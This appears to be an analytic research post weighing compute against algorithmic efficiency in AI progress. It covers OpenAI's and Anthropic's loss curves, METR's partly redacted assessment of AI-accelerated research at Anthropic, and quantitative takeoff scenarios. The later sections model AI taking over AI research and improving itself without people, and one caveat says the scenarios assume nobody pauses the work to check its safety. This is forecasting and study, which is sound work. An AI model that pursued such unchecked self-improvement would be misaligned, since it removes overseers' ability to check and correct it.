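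**Better data** probably helped too, since it was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's small models. It could also make the record misleading, because a company that adds more code to its training text will get a lower loss on code even if the model improves little at anything else. Toby Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's chart. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had already built a test covering 546 kinds of English text and code, because a model's loss on one kind may not predict its loss on the others.

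Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their base models' loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses were closely related, and using one instead of another hardly changed his results. That makes an effect specific to code less likely, although OpenAI's models and its private codebase could behave differently.

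**The tokenizer**, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the chart. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 900, but its average is 1.00. It would look worse by more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

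OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the chart understates progress in 2024 and makes the early years look flatter than they were. The speedup would then be smaller, but this wouldn't explain why loss fell in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. OpenAI also says its held-out data set is small, which makes small differences between models less reliable.

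These explanations can overlap, but they have different implications for the wider dispute. If larger runs caused most of the drop, the record supports the view that compute limits the speed of progress. Better data and delayed human research are real gains in algorithmic efficiency, but people made them while their supply of chips was growing quickly, so they don't show that efficiency could keep rising on a fixed supply. OpenAI's two years of trouble also suggest that researchers can't tell whether some methods work until they try them in a very large run. Only AI-assisted research would be direct evidence for the efficiency side. Based on what OpenAI has published, more compute and a backlog of human research are enough to explain most of the break, unless the floor turns out to be high.

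### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record helps separate these explanations. The company also has strong coding agents, so if AI-assisted research had caused OpenAI's break, Anthropic's loss should have turned downwards at about the same time. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, a company that never fell behind should have a smoother curve.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 work on scaling, published the company's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to Pachocki's proposal. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies tested their models on different data, so one can compare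 the shapes of the curves but not the values.

The smoother curve is roughly what the catching-up explanation predicts. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic sped up. Anthropic may have made its runs larger, or its agents may have started to improve its training methods. METR examined the second possibility inside the company in October, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

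### Gains that loss leaves out

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of how to solve science problems and write code. According to Techkoll's account of Kaplan's article, large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but almost no change in loss.

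OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, which fit the ECI's scale. At about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute, the 22-point gap equals almost five doublings, or a factor of about 30. Pretraining loss doesn't show this gain, which did take more compute, because o3 needed a lot for reinforcement learning and uses many more tokens to answer a question.

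For the same reason, Kaplan worries about using loss as a limit on AI development. Companies that reached the limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also look for better ways to train while they waited, and then move ahead quickly once the limit rose.

Ivanov estimated that such a limit would not affect about half (35 to 75%) of the progress of the best open-weight models, because that share came from something other than lower loss. Among the 19 open-weight models, those with the same base-model loss scored 6.9 ECI points higher for each year later they were released. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies directly to the leading closed models.

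Progress in loss and in measured ability has even sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of ability sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. The measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts each, did not speed up.

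In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest a reason in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on pretraining and on this skill in different proportions over time. If the note is right, longer and better reasoning drove most of the gains in 2024 and 2025, pretraining contributed more in 2026, and the overall pace stayed about the same.

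The breaks in the ECI also came at different times for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's break to help from coding agents, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. A company can therefore double its rate of improvement for a year or two by adopting a method its rival already uses, without a self-improvement loop.

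## How much AI has sped up research inside the companies

Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026. Bigger training runs, better methods that people found, or help from AI could each explain this. METR worked inside the company for eleven weeks to try to separate these causes. OpenAI published figures on its own research in September and again in November.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study that a METR team carried out inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly for data analysis.

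The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it included unreleased Anthropic models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The best models are also approaching full marks on the benchmarks.

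METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Steady growth in training compute could explain much of the old pace, but not the increase. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

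For now, the speed-up comes from people working with AI. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

### The missing evidence

The redactions matter a great deal for the question of compute. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would help show how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more compute. The details of bottlenecks might show whether Anthropic's researchers expect to run short of chips. Without this information, the public can see only a chart of benchmark scores and must rely on METR's account for the rest.

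Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of it suggests causes other than AI, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that one Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation was a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes pointed to hiring; one ranked it first and the other put it in the top two.

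METR's judgement still deserves some weight, because its team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

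Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already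 passed their early-warning threshold, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### The reinforcement-learning explanation

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025 because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. After OpenAI's own doubling in 2024, its pace stayed about constant. OpenAI led the industry at the time, so the whole frontier seemed to speed up.

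OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace of improvement once. If coding agents had doubled it again on top of reinforcement learning, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, which it is not. Anthropic is now ahead partly because its pace before doubling was already a little faster than OpenAI's.

The same history could explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. OpenAI's break came early in METR's comparison period, so the industry's "before" rate already included a good deal of fast progress.

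Data from unreleased models partly address METR's point. Mowshowitz points out that including these models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also points out that they don't fit an explanation one could argue for from public models alone, that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it introduced its larger Mythos models in 2026, and otherwise rose at the old rate. A bigger model could produce such a jump without any faster research.

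dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope rises afterwards to 1.63 times its earlier value. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later gives 1.69. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably other versions of them, so they add less independent evidence than their number suggests. Even so, some lasting increase in slope remains in each of these fits.

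nostalgebraist expects reinforcement learning to produce a lasting increase too. The unreleased models are therefore evidence against a single jump in ability, but they don't show why the slope changed. If AI is the cause and its help keeps growing, the slope should keep getting steeper, whereas adopting a new method once should leave it at a new constant value. dprkay suspects the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. That would favour AI as the cause, but the error bars are too wide to tell.

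METR has seen data its critics haven't, including Anthropic's internal measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, and it still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. But METR also thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025, and the scores have risen along a fairly straight line since then. METR's account fits that steady rise only if AI's contribution grew about as fast as the contribution from other factors shrank. That would be a convenient coincidence, though it is possible, because a new training method often brings its largest gains early.

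### Agents at work in OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

By November some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day at list price, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Over 250 working days, that would be almost $6 million for one person. dprkay guesses that running the models costs OpenAI about a tenth of the list price. That would still be nearly $600,000 a year, which would leave room for only a few more doublings.

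Agents have taken over some work completely. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to an internal help channel also declined. Most of the agents' output is for coding, technical help and monitoring training runs, and very little is for high-level planning. OpenAI says the agents have met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

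OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen. Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of tasks that involve complex inference code, the software that runs trained models. Agents that fail at such code can't be left alone to make automated researchers cheaper to run.

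Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads the charts as showing that agent use grew about tenfold after July and code per contributor grew about eightfold overall, while experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Experiments rose earlier in 2026 and reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown significantly.

A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, because agents can write code for far more experiments than the chips can run. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. But the count doesn't measure the size or quality of experiments. Researchers might be running larger ones. They might also be choosing better ones, which TasteVal suggests strong models can do. Or they might be spending most of the extra tokens on work that has little to do with experiments.

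Grendel1209 argues that the figures count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too. This is a fair challenge, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, because a researcher who runs the same number with fewer bugs and better ideas will make faster progress.

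### Eight times the code

Code is easy to count, so companies often use it to show how much AI helps. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR that some colleagues disagree with, Kwa (2026) worked out what this increase could mean for research.

Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose it took half of their time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else. Kwa uses the same kind of formula as the ρ = 0 case for labour and compute:

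researcher output = code<sup>0.5</sup> × other work<sup>0.5</sup>

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

This answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding and more on everything else, so an eightfold rise in code would mean AI had made coding about 23 times faster. The time saved would raise their output 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, they would spend 95% of their time on it, AI would have made coding only 4.2 times faster, and output would rise 3.1-fold. These effects happen to nearly cancel out at an eightfold increase.

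The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up simple scripts more than difficult code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. Open-source developers in METR's early 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines (range 1.2 to 2.6) when they could use AI. If that applies at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold.

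Faster researchers also have to share machines for their experiments. Kwa cites Greenblatt's suggestion that research speed is roughly labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. The last column of the table applies this formula with compute held constant.

| Assumption about the code | Researcher output | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as before | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
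| AI speeds up simple code more | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| The same, and AI code is 1.8 times as long | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

An eightfold increase in code speeds up research by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Researchers would have to produce 3.5 times as much to double the speed of research.

The true figure could be lower still if people use agents to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a web page for viewing long agent runs. Researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests (METR, *Notes*). Anthropic's count avoids part of this problem because it includes only code that the company merged, but merged code isn't necessarily useful for research.

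On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the estimated gain in researcher output would rise from 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is higher still, but self-reports like this are unreliable. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

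### Real tasks against benchmark forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, and forecasters often extend it by estimating it from ECI scores. Naam compared these estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published on agents inside their companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons projected in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

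For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, where agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

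Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks with a clear right answer, so that a program can mark them. Researchers' real requests can leave out important details, depend on other people's code, or have no agreed test of success.

The 12-minute figure is less discouraging given that agents' success rate falls only from 80% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, which are about 15 times as long. Length is evidently not the main reason agents fail. Naam discusses the objection that some requests may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If a fifth of all requests were like that, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%.

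Naam's comparison is nevertheless a good reason to doubt benchmark-based forecasts of fully automated research, but it is weaker evidence against a speed-up today. An agent that succeeds half the time can still be very useful to a person who checks its work, as long as checking takes much less time than doing the task. METR's figure of 1.9 has a similar weakness to the forecasts because it also comes from benchmarks with well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on those tasks but more slowly at messy research.

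Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has published much less than OpenAI. Naam also calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. Anthropic's agents might do much better than OpenAI's on real tasks, but outsiders can't check.

### Faster research with more chips

All of these companies added chips throughout the period. A rough calculation shows how this affects METR's result. It assumes that half of Anthropic's old pace came from growth in training compute and half from better methods, as it would if compute and efficiency each tripled every year. It also assumes that METR's figures of 1.9 and 80% are correct. In the table, the old pace is 1.

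| Source of progress | Before October 2025 | Now, without AI's help | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better methods | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Compute contributes the same amount as before, so methods have to improve almost three times as fast to bring the total to 1.9. AI's help roughly doubles their rate of improvement, a little more than the code figures suggested for the spring. On these assumptions, better methods now contribute far more to Anthropic's progress than additional compute does, which is the strongest evidence so far that algorithmic efficiency outruns the limits on compute.

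But the 1.4 also depends on chips. Researchers test new methods on a growing stock of chips, and the AI agents that help them run on chips too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use their chips for other work. If half of the efficiency gains come from larger training runs, as the history of pretraining suggests, the 1.4 would fall to about 0.7 once compute stopped growing. Progress would then be slower than it was before October 2025, even with AI's help.

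Compute is similarly important in Kwa's formula. If a company gets eight times the compute over two years while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive, research goes 5.1 times as fast. The extra compute accounts for a factor of about 2.5 and AI's help for a factor of 2.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used to train them with reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly put about 85% of the freed computing power to use on other models. They evidently had more experiments waiting than machines to run them on, although some of those experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

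A doubled pace also doesn't mean that progress can sustain itself. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to sustain itself on fixed hardware, each ECI point must add about 15% to research effort, or 7% at the low end of their estimates. If AI has doubled research effort since early 2025, while Anthropic's models gained at least 16 points on AECI, each point has added less than 5% on average. The latest models may add more per point than the average, and AECI may not use quite the same scale as the ECI, but the gap is wide.

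METR judged that a company that keeps adding chips faces no obvious bottleneck over the next year. No leading company has yet used strong coding agents for a year with a fixed number of chips, so nobody has measured how much of the speed-up would remain under that limit.

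## Scenarios: when efficiency wins and when compute does

Forecasts of what AI researchers could achieve without new chips have to come from models. The four cases below all start when AI has just taken over research at a leading company, giving the company about 1,000 times as much research labour as before. Until then, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew about eightfold a year.

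The table shows the factor by which effective compute grows in each of the next three years. The figures come from the equations in earlier sections and are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover, chips keep growing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1. No new chips, high returns, labour replaces compute | 3 million | 7 | 1.9 |
| 2. No new chips, nothing replaces experiments | 7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
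| 3. Chips grow 2.6-fold a year, returns just below 1 | 100 | 14 | 11 |
| 4. Like case 3, but the chip supply stops at the takeover | 21 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

### Case 1: no new chips, high returns

Suppose r is 1.4 and AI researchers don't need extra experiments, so a fixed stock of chips doesn't cap their speed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally good ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would make software progress about 8 times as fast as in recent years, with a range of 2 to 32. Most of their surveys and calculations gave higher figures, between 10 and 28, but they chose a lower one partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

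At eight times the old pace, efficiency doubles in about a month. If r stayed at 1.4, each doubling would take 0.82 times as long as the one before, and efficiency would become infinite in under six months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by lowering r a little with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do on the hardware. In the table, that limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range.

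On these assumptions, progress speeds up for about six months, until a doubling takes nine days. By then r has fallen below 1, and progress starts to slow. The company gains almost 22 doublings in the first year and fewer than three in the second. The burst fades while software is still several thousand times less efficient than it could be, because the remaining improvements are hard to find.

The outcome depends mostly on r. If r starts at 0.7 instead of 1.4, the first year's gain falls from 3 million-fold to about 40-fold. Other changes matter less. If AI researchers duplicate a lot of each other's work (λ = 0.5), the first year still brings 18 doublings, or about 260,000-fold. If the limit is only six orders of magnitude away, the first year brings 14 doublings, or about 16,000-fold.

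### How far efficiency is from its limits

Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a halfway mark. A brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and 30 years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a person becomes an expert using roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They suppose the first AI able to take over research needs 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP of training, about 20 times as much as Grok 4. Its training would then be 10,000 times less efficient than a human's. Both FLOP figures are uncertain, so they use a range of 100 to 1 million for this efficiency gap.

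They then consider how much better than a human a learner could be:

- **More experience.** Chinchilla scaling calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A brain has around 10<sup>14</sup> connections but takes in only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If the same rule applied to brains, a better balance could save a factor of 10 to 100,000.
- **Better lessons.** People spend little of their time studying their own field, and most teaching material is far from ideal. Fixing both could save a factor of 9 to 3,000.
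- **Fewer physical constraints.** Signals in a brain travel slowly, and each connection can learn only from its neighbours. Removing such constraints could save a factor of 3 to 100.
- **Better algorithms and teamwork.** Improved learning rules, the best of the variation between people, and direct sharing of thoughts between copies could together save a factor of 27 to 3,000.

These factors multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 in case they have counted some gains twice. Including the gap between AI and human learning, the total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

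They admit that much of this is guesswork. The largest factor applies a rule for language models to brains, which may learn very differently. The gains would also far exceed anything on record. The fastest improvement they found in training efficiency was about a hundredfold in three years, for matching GPT-2. The estimate is also of how much more a fixed amount of training could achieve. They think there is much less room to reduce the compute needed for a given ability, since no one could train a human-level system on a trivial amount.

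### The chances of a burst

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values. For r, they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They adjusted the computer-vision estimate of 1.4 much as Eth and Davidson had, and lowered it further because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
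|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a recent year's gains from compute and software combined, with half attributed to each. Software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. The initial eightfold speed-up would achieve that even if progress never accelerated further, so the 60% estimate is mostly a judgement about how much AI systems would speed up research at the start. Fitting ten years into one requires software to improve 20 times as fast on average, which usually takes both high returns to research effort and distant limits on software progress.

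At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, effective compute would grow 1,000-fold in three years and a million-fold in six. Using Ryan Greenblatt's estimates, Davidson and Houlden suggest that the million-fold rise could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed to 30 million working at 120 times human speed, each far more capable than the best person.

The results barely change when the model includes the time needed to train each new generation, because a company can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. When AI takes over gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, though Davidson and Houlden also used more favourable values for r and the limits in that version.

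The main weakness of the percentages is that they are based on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which rules out a hard ceiling. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check its safety.

### Case 2: nothing replaces experiments

In the next scenario, r is still 1.4, but AI researchers are poor substitutes for experiments, and the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall. With ρ at −0.5 and compute given half the weight, the takeover brings research almost to its ceiling of four times the old speed, so adding more AI researchers barely helps.

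Ideas keep getting harder to find, and research can't speed up to compensate. Efficiency rises sevenfold in the first year, compared with threefold in an ordinary year. By the end of that year, progress is back to its old pace and still slowing. Even with ρ at −0.2, which caps research at 32 times its old speed, the burst lasts only about five months longer. Efficiency then rises about 36-fold in the first year and threefold in the second.

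If the compute needed for experiments fell as fast as the compute needed to run AI researchers, this case would turn into the first one, with a slower start. The first doubling would take about two months, and each later doubling would take 0.82 times as long as the one before. Whether this happens can't be inferred from the elasticity of substitution, which describes what a given mix of labour and machines can do at one moment and leaves out whether discoveries reduce the compute that later experiments need.

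A more general model of research on fixed compute includes this effect, along with the possibility that better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. At ρ = 0, progress accelerates if

r × [α × c + (1 − α) × l] > 1

Here α is the weight on compute. Each time efficiency doubles, the number of experiments the company can run doubles c times, and the useful labour from its AI researchers doubles l times. The thresholds in the section on experiments assume that l is 1, so doubling efficiency only doubles the number of researchers. But Davidson and Houlden judge that doubling training efficiency is worth about as much as doubling the number of copies twice, mostly because the company can train a more capable model.

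With l at 2 and α at two-thirds, the threshold for r falls from 3 to 1.5 if experiments need as much compute as before, and from 1.5 to 1 if they need 1.4 times less. Published estimates of r lie around these lower thresholds, so the case for acceleration on fixed chips depends heavily on how much smarter AI researchers become. Past research in other fields offers little evidence about this, because its discoveries rarely made the researchers themselves more capable.

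### Case 3: chips keep coming

In the third case, the company's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world total. The value of r is 0.95, the figure for language models from Ho and Whitfill's company data. Compute gets two-thirds of the weight, ρ is 0 and the compute needed per experiment does not fall, so a thousand times the labour makes research ten times as fast.

The takeover brings one very good year, in which efficiency rises 40-fold and effective compute about 100-fold. After that, growth settles towards a rate set by the supply of chips:

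doublings of efficiency per doubling of compute = r ÷ [1 − r × (1 − α)]

With these values, efficiency doubles about 1.4 times each time the stock of chips doubles. Effective compute eventually grows about tenfold a year, not much faster than before the takeover. AI has made the company's software much better, but growth again depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. If chip growth then fell to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would eventually grow only about 2.6-fold a year. This case lasts as long as someone keeps paying for more chips and finding the power to run them.

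METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of only eight parameters. If compute and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times as high as today. That would be an enormous change even without a self-sustaining acceleration, but it depends on compute continuing to grow for years. The forecast dates from February 2026, before most of the evidence that AI had sped up research at Anthropic.

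The outcome would be very different if the compute needed for experiments fell as fast as the compute needed to run AI researchers. Even with r still at 0.95, efficiency would eventually double 19 times for every doubling of compute. Progress would still depend on chips in principle, but a small increase in their number would produce a large gain in efficiency.

### Case 4: the supply stops at the takeover

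The fourth case is the same as the third, except that no more chips arrive after the day AI takes over. Research immediately goes ten times as fast, while the effect of the missing chips builds up over years. If chips had kept arriving, the company would have had 2.6 times as much compute as it does by the end of the first year, nearly 7 times as much by the end of the second, and 18 times as much by the end of the third.

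For about 22 months, the company stays ahead of where it would have been with human researchers and a normal supply of chips. Then it falls behind, because effective compute is growing less than 2.4-fold a year instead of eightfold. Someone watching only the first year could easily conclude that efficiency had outrun compute.

A complete stop is unlikely, because factories would keep making chips even if investment levelled off. If the company's stock of chips still grew 1.6-fold a year, it would stay ahead for about four years.

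Scale-dependent gains would instead shorten the company's lead. If half of the old efficiency gains came from larger training runs, those gains would stop along with the chips, and the lead would last about 14 months instead of 22. Tom Davidson thinks this problem is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so little of the measured gain would come from larger scale. He may be right about the companies' own figures, but those aren't published, and most public estimates compare models trained years apart.

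The timing of a stall in chip supply matters most. If new chips stopped arriving while AI was only doubling the speed of research, roughly what METR's estimate implies for Anthropic today, the company would fall behind its previous trajectory in about a month. Memory shortages should last until at least the end of 2027, and several forecasters expect AI to take over research that year. If that slips by even a year or two, a chip shortage could have the larger effect first. Before accounting for any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expected progress to slow as growth in training compute and staff slowed.

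### A model built around judgement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also covers the years before the takeover and allows the supply of compute to change. In the first of its three stages, AI learns to do all of a company's programming. In the second, its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, rises to match the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself without people.

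The project expects the value of better programming to fade, because a company can write code for more experiments than it has chips to run. In its fastest scenarios, better research taste alone keeps progress accelerating. A system with better taste learns more from each experiment, which helps it build a next system with still better taste. Progress keeps accelerating this way only if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Otherwise the acceleration dies out, and reaching superintelligence requires more chips. The simulations include both outcomes.

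Better research taste, such as the skill TasteVal measures, offers a way out of the second case even if experiments need just as much compute, because it raises the limit on progress.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers, estimated a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automated programming to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three years. Both estimates are higher than the model's. One of Lifland's reasons was that companies with a huge supply of labour could move to research that needs less compute.

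Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, corrected the model so that a software improvement takes effect only after a training run. This lowered the model's estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. In the first case, where efficiency doubles every nine days, an AI model that took 100 days to train would be eleven doublings out of date by the time training finished. Training runs could be shorter, but that would leave less of the efficiency gain for improving the AI model.

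### What the forecasters expect

Three months after that correction, the same group changed its forecasts sharply. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that they all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November.

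Most of their simpler extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the change depends largely on one assessment with a wide margin of error. Most of these methods also forecast when AI will take over research, but those dates don't show which of the four cases follows.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed compute.

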